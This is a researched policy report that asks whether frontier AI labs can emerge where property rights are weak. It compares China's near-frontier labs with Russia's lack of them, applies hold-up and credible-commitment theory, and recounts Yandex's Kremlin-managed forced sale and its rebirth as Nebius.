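# Can frontier AI labs emerge where property rights are weak and elites unaccountable?

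## What a frontier AI lab needs and where such labs exist

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the best in the world at the time. At the end of 2026, the leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are near-frontier labs, with models months behind the leaders'. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs trying to reach the frontier, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the two countries. China's labs pose a problem for a familiar argument in economics, that new technology depends on owners who can trust courts to protect what they build, because China has no courts independent of the ruling party.

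The economist Aleksei Kiselev applied the argument to AI in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a July 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He took his diagnosis from Loren Graham, a historian of Russian technology, who blamed Russia's failure to commercialise its inventions on weak property rights, a lack of political competition and the absence of an independent legal system. Kiselev added that Russian research spending has barely moved as a share of GDP since 2010, and that members of Iran's elite seized the internet companies that flourished there in the 2010s. He concluded that technology stagnates wherever a small circle holds all the power, and that a "Russian OpenAI" is therefore a pipe dream.

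Yet in the same commentary, Kiselev names DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT as a product that is transforming the world economy, and he does not explain how a Chinese lab came to build one. By one of his own indicators, stock market value as a share of GDP, China (80 percent) was much closer to Russia (45 percent) than to the United States (195 percent) in 2020, but it has near-frontier labs. Either his rule is too strong, or something in China serves the function he assigns to courts.

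### The inputs and what they cost

A lab needs researchers, data, electricity, capital and compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. It also needs customers, or a backer willing to fund it without them. Anthropic ranks compute first. It argues that talent and data matter little when chips are short, and that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The company competes with Chinese labs and lobbies for tighter chip export controls, so it has an interest in that ranking. But it also reports that executives at leading Chinese labs say the shortage of compute is a main constraint.

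Training budgets differ enormously. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is 4 × 10²⁴, or 125 times less. (Epoch AI labels the first figure speculative and the second confident.)

A rough calculation converts these numbers into dollars. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of that period, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, Grok 4 would have needed about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek-R1 would have needed 2.8 million chip-hours and cost less than $6 million.

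Finishing the larger job in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs around 200 megawatts. If each costs $40,000, including its share of networking and the building, the data centre costs nearly $6 billion. These estimates depend on the assumptions used and describe the scale of 2025. They exclude salaries, failed experiments and the chips that serve users afterwards. The difference in cost between the two jobs still matters for Kiselev's argument. One rich founder could pay to train a model that follows the leaders closely, but a lab that aims to lead has to persuade many people to tie up billions in assets that a government could take.

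The United States is furthest ahead in capital. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This somewhat overstates the American lead, since it covers only private money and the Chinese state invests too. China is no better placed in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the same paper, Anthropic credits China with real strengths in researchers, energy and data.

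The first thing Russia lacks is customers. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) puts the country's AI software market at 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025. The Chinese lab Z.ai alone took in $105 million that year, according to the US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Investors do not wait for revenue, though. Z.ai was valued at $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion by mid-July. Any doubts those shareholders had about Chinese courts did not stop them from buying.

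### Weak property rights and unaccountable elites

In this report, property rights are weak when owners cannot rely on courts to stop the state or its allies from taking or controlling their assets. Expropriation means taking an asset, or control of it, without full payment, including through a forced sale at a discount. Elites, meaning rulers and their associates, are unaccountable when neither elections, courts nor the press can effectively restrain them.

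Kiselev treats insecure property and unaccountable elites as a single condition. They do occur together in Russia, but either can exist without the other. Hong Kong under British rule had courts that investors trusted and a governor whom no resident had elected. In other places, voters can remove a government but judges sell verdicts. What the Chinese case can prove depends on which condition is supposed to cause stagnation. If it is concentrated power itself, China's labs are a direct counterexample. If it is insecure property, the labs could grow because a ruler might protect chosen companies without giving voters any power or other companies the same legal protection.

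The best-known measure of such institutions is the World Justice Project's *Rule of Law Index 2025*, which uses surveys of experts and households to record how people perceive and experience the law in 143 countries. Each country's score, from 0 to 1, combines eight factors: legal limits on government, corruption, official openness, basic rights, physical safety, regulatory enforcement, civil courts and criminal courts. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, run from the University of Gothenburg, instead asks specialists on each country to rate many separate features of its politics, including the security of private property and the power of judges to restrain the executive, so users can examine autocracy and property security separately.

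Good courts are clearly not enough to produce a frontier AI lab. The World Justice Project ranks the United States 27th overall for rule of law, 36th for constraints on government powers and 37th for civil justice. None of the 26 countries ranked above it has a frontier lab of its own, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI lists under both the United States and the United Kingdom. *Cyprus moves up a place to 30th in world rule of law* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports a score of 0.67 for Cyprus, which is not expected to produce a frontier lab either. It is harder to determine whether good courts are necessary, and China is the main evidence that they are not.

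The scores have several weaknesses. Expropriation without lawful process is one of the index's 44 sub-factors, so a country can do badly on it and still have a respectable total. A national average also can't show whether the owner of a favoured AI company is better protected than the owner of a market stall. People in a repressive state may not give candid answers about their government. Changes in method can also distort comparisons over time. For its *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard 2026* (2026), a rival measure aimed at companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had to reconstruct its 2021 scores to separate these from real change. Russia's score on the World Justice Project's index fell by 4.9 percent in 2025, the steepest drop among the countries the organisation singled out. This confirms that Russia's score is declining, but the country already had no leading lab before the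 drop.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

A lab is "seven months behind" if the best American models reached its model's score seven months before that model came out. Calculating this lag requires a common scale for all models. Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and sets the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Leading models have gained about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, or 1.25 a month.

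Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6. That falls between two earlier American leaders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0, March 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (146.8, April 2025). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three ways to estimate how far DeepSeek-V3.2 lagged behind the American frontier. Counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weaker model, gives a little over eight months, which overstates the lag. Counting from o3 gives seven and a half, which understates it. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, fits smooth lines through the scores and compares those. A crude version divides the 9.4-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, by 1.25 points of progress a month, which also gives seven and a half months. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates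 are less precise than they look, because Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, equivalent to five months of progress.

CAISI, a US government evaluator, runs its own tests of Chinese models' general ability and hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry at Epoch AI repeated the comparison in November 2026 with a newer model from Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight models are largely Chinese, so figures for open-weight models are a fair proxy for Chinese ones.

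| Evaluator | Date or period | Ability | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | General | Best Chinese models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
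| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | November 2026 | Cyber | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Until the summer of 2026 the gap seemed to be shrinking. UK AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the current Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of web-interface coding, and Axios judged in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had nearly erased the American lead.

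In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its overall index around harder coding and science tasks, and gave 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points under the old version and by 12 under the new one, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi had the top score on one coding benchmark, but it scored 34 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

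By early December, new American releases had widened the gap to 18 points. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur writing in China, lists scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked twelfth. He thinks the new tests are fairer because they give more weight to long independent work than to answering questions.

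Ordinary users notice much less of a difference. Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed a Google model first on Arena in late November with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, 22nd with 1,488. On that type of scale, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the Google model about 56 percent of the time. For general use in mid-2026, a lag of about six months is a reasonable summary. The lag is probably longer for difficult scientific work, but nobody has yet converted the December scores into months.

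Neither figure suggests stagnation, but sources disagree about how much of the progress is China's own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic agrees, and adds that Chinese labs get around the export controls on chips. By contrast, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's August model, says that distillation is not how Chinese labs keep pace, and 祁 attributes most of the progress to better algorithms and more efficient training.

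If the committee is right, Kiselev could still make a narrower claim, that countries with weak property rights can follow the frontier but cannot set it. That fits the record so far, since every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. But distillation does not explain why China follows closely and Russia does not. Russian developers could also have trained on the outputs of American models, and they could download DeepSeek's weights for free. Sanctions have made chips harder for them to buy, though Chinese labs face export controls too. Russia still has only what Kiselev calls niche products, built for the domestic market and above all for the state.

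## Why insecure property should prevent such labs, and what can replace it

Kiselev's preferred explanation for Russia's lag, insecure property, rests on what economists call the hold-up problem. Before a data centre is built, the investor can still put the money elsewhere, so a ruler who wants the investment will promise to leave it alone. Once the money has been spent on a building and machines, the ruler can gain by breaking that promise. An investor who foresees this does not build, even if the promise is sincere when the ruler makes it. The ruler loses too, because there is no data centre to tax.

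### Why promises fail

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how England dealt with this problem in the seventeenth century. Investors need what they call a credible commitment, a promise not to expropriate that investors believe because breaking it would hurt the ruler. A ruler can make one by honouring agreements year after year, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. North and Weingast think the first method has rarely lasted. A ruler who expects to borrow again values a good reputation, but one fighting for survival cares little about future loans, and European monarchs were often at war. Rulers also have less reason to keep their promises when they find another source of money. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

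The Stuart kings borrowed without any such commitment. In 1604–05 the Crown raised a "forced loan" of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. The courts also became independent of the Crown. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, and North and Weingast infer that lenders had started to believe the government's promises.

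Historians dispute parts of this account. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) presents critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The paper responds by crediting a different set of constitutional reforms. Stasavage's argument in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (2002) matters more for AI. He argues that institutions that can veto a government's decisions may make its promises more credible, depending on the interests of the parties that control them. A parliament full of a lab's competitors, for example, would not protect the lab. If Stasavage is right, England's lenders were safe because a powerful body shared their interests, and in principle a lab's owner could have a similarly powerful ally in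 a country without the rule of law.

An autocrat could also copy the English solution and create independent courts. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024), a survey of research on autocracies, explains why few do. People who fear expropriation put in little effort, so a dictator might well gain by giving them some power to protect themselves. But they could use that power to demand more, and eventually to remove the dictator. A dictator who foresees this keeps full control and accepts a poorer country.

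### How much risk an investor can bear

Insecure property does not stop all investment, and a simple example shows where the limit lies. Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build (in billions of dollars, say) and its owner needs 11 back after five years. Left alone, it returns 15. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler takes it during those five years. If seizure means total loss, the owner receives 15 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing, so the investment pays only if

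15(1 − *p*) ≥ 11, which gives *p* ≤ 4/15, or about 27 percent.

If the annual risk *q* is constant, the chance of getting through five years is (1 − *q*)⁵. Setting that equal to 11/15 gives a limit on *q* of about 6 percent a year.

Now suppose that the ruler's associates force the owner to sell at half the full value, for 7.5. The condition becomes

15(1 − *p*) + 7.5*p* ≥ 11, which gives *p* ≤ 4/7.5, or about 53 percent.

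That is about 14 percent a year. The owner would invest even if a forced sale were slightly more likely than not. If the forced price were at least 11, or 73 percent of full value, the owner would invest however likely a forced sale was.

Forced sales do happen. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a leading Russian digital bank, publicly criticised the invasion of Ukraine and later said the government had pressured him into selling his 35 percent stake without a chance to negotiate. According to Gateway House, an Indian think tank, a group controlled by the oligarch Vladimir Potanin took over the bank.

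The example overstates the risk of total loss that an investor would accept. Getting 11 back after five years is a return of only about 2 percent a year, and an owner who needs 13 can accept no more than a 13 percent chance of total loss. The example also assumes that the business will succeed, which no lab can count on. If there is a one-in-five chance that the data centre earns nothing even when the ruler leaves it alone, the expected return falls from 15 to 12 and the acceptable risk drops sharply.

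| Chance of commercial success | Highest acceptable risk of total loss | Highest acceptable risk of a forced sale at half value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 27 percent over five years (6 percent a year) | 53 percent over five years (14 percent a year) |
| 80 percent | 8 percent over five years (2 percent a year) | 17 percent over five years (4 percent a year) |

A speculative project may therefore be ruled out by a political risk that a safe one could bear. Training a model with proven methods is safer than trying to overtake the leaders, so insecure property should hurt a would-be leader more than a follower. A bigger reward for success would make more political risk tolerable, but it would also give the ruler more reason to seize the lab.

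### When rulers block technology

A ruler can also prevent a lab from emerging without stealing anything. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that governments may refuse technology that would make their countries richer and give them more to tax because of a "political replacement effect". New technology can enrich rivals or cause upheaval, so a ruler who allows it may lose power before enjoying the gains. The tsars resisted railways and industry for this reason. In 1860, Russia's industrialisation per head was 8 on a scale where Britain's in 1900 is 100, while Britain's was already 64. Russia industrialised after losing the Crimean War, and the turmoil its rulers had feared came in the revolution of 1905.

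As an invented example, suppose a ruler who stays in power collects 100 without a new technology and 120 with it. If the technology cuts the chance of staying in power from 95 percent to 75 percent, the ruler expects 95 without it and 90 with it, and so blocks it. A ruler so secure that the chance falls only to 94 percent expects about 113 with the technology and allows it. A ruler who faces serious competition also allows it, because voters or rivals would punish stagnation. A foreign threat has a similar effect. If falling behind an enemy would cut the first ruler's chance of staying in power without the technology to 70 percent, that ruler would expect only 70 from blocking it and 90 from allowing it.

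So the rulers most likely to block a technology are those who have some hold on power but fear losing it. This contradicts Kiselev's rule as he states it, since a small circle that feels completely safe has no reason to block technology. China's leaders have no organised rival at home and a powerful one abroad, so the model predicts on both counts that they would allow AI. They might even welcome it for political reasons. The economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors have modelled how AI can help an autocrat stay in power.

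Russia is harder to explain this way. Acemoglu and Robinson expect more blocking where rulers enjoy large rents (income they receive because they hold power), and Russia's rulers have oil and gas. But Russia also faces powerful foreign adversaries, and Kiselev himself reports that its elites have wanted a digital economy since at least 2016. German Gref, who runs the state-owned bank Sber, said that year that a digital economy could be an alternative to dependence on oil and gas. If rulers want the technology and still do not get it, the hold-up problem looks like a better explanation than the kind of fear the tsars had of railways.

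### What a ruler can take from a lab

The data centre in the example is the easiest part of a lab to seize. Its owner cannot move the building or its power supply, and a government that controls the ports can stop the chips from leaving. The safeguard therefore has to deter seizure, or the lab has to rent its compute abroad. Seizing chips brings a less lasting benefit than seizing an oil field, which produces for decades. Chips become outdated within years, so a government that takes them soon has to find someone to pay for the next set.

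Model weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. After a theft, the owner still has a working model, but no longer the only one. At the recent pace of progress, the stolen copy will be well behind the leading models a year later. Protecting weights requires good computer security and courts that punish the theft of trade secrets. A lab can also publish its weights and earn money from services built on them, which leaves much less to steal. Keeping a copy in another country protects the owner from losing the model altogether, but it doesn't stop a government from using its own copy.

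Researchers carry their knowledge with them, so a ruler can only pressure them to stay. They need the freedom to leave and confidence that the shares or bonuses they earn will be paid. That freedom also helps protect the owner of the chips, because a lab whose staff have left is worth much less to whoever seized it. But it also means the country can lose researchers to foreign labs. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point out that Chinese researchers already make up a significant share of leading American AI teams. A government can respond with exit control, which restricts people, companies, money or technology from leaving. That keeps current staff in place but gives future recruits a reason to start their careers elsewhere.

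A lab can also lose its customers even if nobody seizes its property. Nebius, which was founded by Russians and is based in the Netherlands, signed a contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev argues that a Russia-based company could not win such a contract, because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. A promise not to take the owner's shares would not solve this problem, because customers would need to believe a separate promise about their data.

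### Four substitutes for the rule of law

Selective protection is security of property for chosen firms, without a guarantee for everyone else. The standard example comes from *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, which covers Mexico between 1876 and 1929. In *On The Politics of Property Rights by Haber, Razo, and Maurer*, Bates (2004) summarises their finding that the economy kept growing despite a revolution and a civil war. *It's Not Personal, It's Strictly Business*, a review essay on Mexican economic history, identifies "vertical political integration" as the central concept in their explanation. In this arrangement, a company shares its profits with a powerful third party who can punish the government for breaking its promises. Politicians under the dictator Porfirio Díaz needed to protect only the companies whose allies could hurt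 them. After the revolution, manufacturers rebuilt the arrangement with different enforcers.

For an AI lab, the enforcer could be a ministry, a province or a large company that depends on its models. The protection ends if that ally loses power, loses interest or decides to take the lab for itself. Maintaining the alliance also takes money and attention. In the feature article *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the Oxford economist Frey (2025) argues that firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative, and that weak legal protection forces them to spend resources on alliances instead of research. If he is right, selective protection often covers the wrong companies, because it favours firms whose allies were in place before the technology arrived.

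A ruler's long-term stake in growth can also protect owners. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and taxes. The stationary bandit leaves people enough to keep producing, and even pays for roads and order, because he will collect a share of all future income. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on such public goods until the last dollar spent raises income by only three dollars.

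Whether a ruler seizes a data centre depends heavily on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose the ruler taxes 3 of the 15 that the data centre returns. The owner keeps 12, enough to justify building a new one every five years. Seizing the data centre brings in 15 once, and nobody builds again. Taxing it brings in 3 now and another 3 in each later period that the ruler stays in power. If *s* is the chance of surviving from one period to the next, the stream of taxes is worth 3/(1 − *s*), which reaches 15 only when *s* is at least 80 percent. If the researchers would leave after a seizure and cut the data centre's value to 7.5, a 60 percent chance is enough, so the staff's freedom to leave can make up for a ruler's weaker hold on power.

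Olson expected this kind of protection to be temporary. No judge can enforce an autocrat's promise, and a disputed succession can suddenly shorten everyone's horizon, so he expected good growth under autocracy to last only one or two rulers. Egorov and Sonin identify an exception in ruling parties that regularly replace their leaders and so can outlive any one of them. They say the Chinese Communist Party managed this between 1976 and 2019. Their end date suggests that China's labs now depend more on one man's plans than its manufacturers did in the 1990s. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao did not behave like the profit-maximising ruler Olson describes. A ruler may care more about ideology, war or personal control than about revenue, in which case a long horizon does not protect anyone.

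Under borrowed law, a company uses the courts, company registers and stock exchanges of a foreign country or special zone because its home courts are not independent. The economist Yasheng Huang argues that Hong Kong played this role in the rise of mainland Chinese firms. Borrowed law works best for things a foreign court can reach, such as shares, contracts and money in foreign banks. A foreign court can give investors a fair hearing about who owns the parent company, but it cannot send police to recover a data centre in Moscow. The protection fails if the home state controls the people and machines and ignores foreign judgments, or if it imposes exit control before the company can move. The foreign government can also withdraw the protection by imposing sanctions or excluding the company from its markets.

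State capital, meaning investment by government funds or state-owned companies, avoids the hold-up problem because there is no private owner to fear that the government will seize the data centre. But it has a different commitment problem. Governments often keep funding failed projects that a private investor would abandon, and managers who know this have less reason to succeed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Guo and Xu see it in China's borrowing for AI and chips. The political scientist Jennifer Lind, who is far more positive about Chinese technology than they are, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, that she expects evidence to emerge of much waste and corruption in the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on semiconductors.

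Even with state capital, researchers still need a reason to believe that the government will reward their discoveries and let them pursue ideas that officials dislike. State capital is also a poor safeguard for private shareholders in a mixed company, because the state can use its stake either to defend the firm or to take it over.

### Rival forecasts for China's labs

China has used all four substitutes to some degree, and scholars disagree about how far they can take its labs. Guo and Xu, two economists at Stanford, think the limit is low. The party can concentrate resources and produce "shining stars" like DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but an industrial revolution requires a long series of breakthroughs that build on one another. They say no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. Their argument depends as much on demand as on courts.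 High American wages create demand for automation, while China suffers from weak demand and falling prices. In 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while China's leading models had between 10 and 150 million monthly users each, mostly at home and at very low prices. Their argument implies that Chinese labs will occasionally produce impressive models but earn little revenue and fall further behind the leaders.

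Frey's forecast depends on how mature the technology is. He accepts that the Soviet Union and China both grew fast for decades without secure private property. He argues that central authorities are good at spreading methods that already work, but that decentralised competition is better at finding new ones. When the Soviet Union tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, officials directed the research, while engineers in California could move between start-ups trying different ideas. Japan had a milder form of the same problem. About two-thirds of its research spending went on improving processes, which suited cars and televisions but left it behind in software. Frey's theory predicts that Chinese labs will stay close while progress comes from refining known methods, and fall back when it requires new ones. He warns that the United States could lose its own advantage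 if a few large companies come to control AI.

In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) disputes the older view that autocrats face a "king's dilemma", in which they must either loosen control and risk losing power or keep it and stagnate. She argues that China's leaders found a third option, which she calls smart authoritarianism. They opened universities and parts of the economy, invested in education and research, and replaced much open violence with surveillance and subtle censorship. In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), she adds that they also let students and scientists travel and join research networks abroad.

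Lind's theory allows for the government sometimes treating companies badly. She told The Wire China that its leaders knowingly give up some growth to keep power, and compared them to sailors who keep tightening and loosening a sail. For AI labs, this predicts crackdowns followed by recoveries, with AI models good enough to compete but not necessarily the best. It also predicts imitators in the Gulf, where Lind sees Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates following this approach. She told Hendrix that autocracies do not seem to be at a disadvantage in AI, but that the question is not settled. She sees a danger for such a regime if officials start telling its leaders only what they want to hear, leaving them badly informed.

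Lind's evidence bears more on concentrated power than on insecure property. She lists property rights among the conditions a regime must at least partly provide for innovation to happen, and her leading model, Singapore, combines one-party dominance with commercial courts that foreign investors trust. Bequelin (2026), in *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of her book *Autocracy 2.0*, argues that China may have succeeded despite its political system, because it also had a vast home market, a wealthy diaspora and the luck to become a low-cost exporter just as world trade was expanding. He adds that selective control requires a state to know where it can safely allow more freedom, and that few autocracies can do this. If he is right, China's labs are weak evidence that Russia or Iran could produce such labs.

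The two sides disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. Lind accepts that China has been weaker at science-based invention than at process innovation, which means making things cheaper and better, and Guo and Xu accept that China can produce a lab like DeepSeek. A Chinese lab that trails American labs by six months fits both accounts. If Chinese labs repeatedly introduced methods that American labs had to copy, that would count heavily against Frey and against Guo and Xu. If the gap instead grew to years and stayed there after the government loosened its control, that would count heavily against Lind's theory.

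China's limited access to chips complicates that test. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent in 2025 and China's at 15 percent, and they attribute the gap to a lack of funding as well as foreign export controls. Funding looks like the weaker explanation, because investors eagerly bought Z.ai's shares in 2026. If Chinese labs fall further behind because US export controls keep them from buying chips, we will learn little about Chinese property rights from their failure.

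## Yandex and Nebius: a forced sale in Russia and a new company abroad

Yandex was the Russian company with the best chance of becoming an AI lab. It launched its search engine in 1997 and stayed ahead of Google in Russia for most of the next 25 years. The Bell's *Yandex*, an account by independent Russian journalists of the company's sale, calls it arguably the country's most innovative company and notes that Google's founders once tried to buy it.

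Ranking search results is a machine-learning problem because a program has to learn from past searches which pages to put first. In 2009 Yandex introduced MatrixNet, a ranking method that combines thousands of simple decision rules, and physicists at CERN later used it to sort particle collisions. CatBoost, a related tool that Yandex released free in 2017, became popular with programmers abroad. In June 2022 the company published YaLM 100B, an open-weight language model that it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. The model had 100 billion parameters, a little over half as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Few companies could train a model that large at the time, although size is a poor guide to ability.

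Yandex also had foreign capital. In 2011 the company and its early backers sold $1.3 billion of shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. The buyers became part-owners of Yandex N.V., a Dutch company that owned the Russian businesses. Shareholders could therefore rely on Dutch courts and American disclosure rules, even though nearly all the users, engineers and servers were in Russia.

### How the state gained control

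By 2008 Yandex's influence and its plan to list in America had alarmed the Kremlin, according to The Bell. In 2009 the state-controlled bank Sberbank paid one euro for a "golden share", which let it veto the sale of any stake of 25 percent or more. Investors still bought shares when Yandex listed on Nasdaq two years later. They knew what the state could block, and the golden share gave it no power to take anything from them.

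Pavel Durov's experience at VK, Russia's largest social network, suggested that formal vetoes were not the only danger. Durov, who co-founded the company in 2006, said that in late 2013 the security service demanded data on the organisers of Ukraine's protest movement and that he refused. He sold his 12 percent stake in January 2014, lost his job as chief executive in April and left the country. By September a company controlled by the oligarch Alisher Usmanov owned all of VK. State-linked companies took control in 2021, and the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, became chief executive. Kiselev notes that VK's shares have lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years, despite state support and little competition.

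In 2019, a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of any important internet company to 20 percent, and Yandex's share price fell sharply. The company agreed to move the golden share to a new foundation, whose board it shared with Russian universities and business associations. The foundation could veto purchases of stakes of 10 percent or more and deals involving Russian users' personal data or important intellectual property. The bill's author then withdrew it. Yandex had given up some control in return for some security, a bargain that resembles the selective protection described in the previous section and that lasted a little over two years.

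Yandex's news service, which showed the day's top headlines to millions of people on the company's home page, was a separate source of trouble. From 2017 a new law made large news aggregators liable for the stories they displayed unless these came from media registered with the state, so Yandex dropped unregistered outlets. Obeying the Kremlin protected the company in Russia, but it led to sanctions against Arkady Volozh, its co-founder and chief executive. The European Union imposed them in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, citing Yandex's promotion of state media and demotion of content critical of the Kremlin. Volozh resigned, and Yandex sold the news service to VK later that year.

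### The sale

The invasion made the Dutch structure unworkable. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares within days, and Volozh decided to leave. *Yandex N.V. leaves Russia in largest corporate exit* (Aris, 2024) notes that Volozh had moved to Israel in 2014 and started working on international businesses there. The plan was to sell the Russian companies and keep the foreign ones.

Since December 2022, Russia had required owners from countries it calls unfriendly, including Yandex's Dutch parent, to get government approval for a sale and to sell at a discount of at least half. Reuters' *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal* describes about two years of negotiations, during which nationalisation was a risk and Volozh angered Moscow by condemning the invasion as "barbaric".

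In February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell its Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, in cash and Yandex N.V. shares. The Bell lists the buyers as senior managers, a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil, and the investors Alexander Chachava, Pavel Prass and Alexander Ryazanov. *IN BRIEF* (2024), from the Russian state news agency TASS, adds that the managers would be the largest co-owners.

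According to The Bell, Kiriyenko oversaw the search for buyers. The Bell expected Prass to represent the interests of Yury Kovalchuk, a friend of Vladimir Putin who could not take part openly because he was under sanctions. The consortium bought through a closed fund that does not have to disclose its ultimate owners, so the named investors could later be replaced without outsiders knowing. No one has shown that Kovalchuk owns any of Yandex. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Billionaire Volozh's Wealth Jumps After Breakup With Russia* (2025) calls the deal a "Kremlin-managed breakup", which fits the evidence better than the Kremlin's public position that it welcomed an agreement between shareholders.

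The sale closed in two stages, the second in July 2024. Yandex N.V. received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, Reuters reported. It kept a cloud-computing company, the data-labelling firm Toloka, the self-driving car developer Avride and the online school TripleTen, along with a data centre in Finland and 1,300 employees. It then renamed itself Nebius Group. The European Union had lifted its sanctions on Volozh in March, which allowed him to return as chief executive.

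### What the owners lost

Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* puts the whole group's average market value over the three months before the deal at 918 billion roubles ($10.2 billion), and says the businesses for sale brought in more than 95 percent of its revenue. Suppose they also made up 95 percent of its value. The loss is then

0.95 × 918 − 475 ≈ 397 billion roubles,

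or $4.4 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The buyers paid about 54 percent of what the businesses were worth. If the foreign businesses had more promise than their revenue suggests and made up 20 percent of the group's value, the loss falls to $2.9 billion.

This method values the returned shares at the low price implied by the deal. The owners who stayed with the Dutch company did somewhat better. Yandex N.V. had about 361 million shares before the sale, each worth about $28 at the market value above. Afterwards, 199 million shares remained, and the company held about $14 in cash for each. Even counting another $2.60 a share for the foreign businesses (5 percent of the old group's value), these owners lost nearly $12 a share, or $2.3 billion in total.

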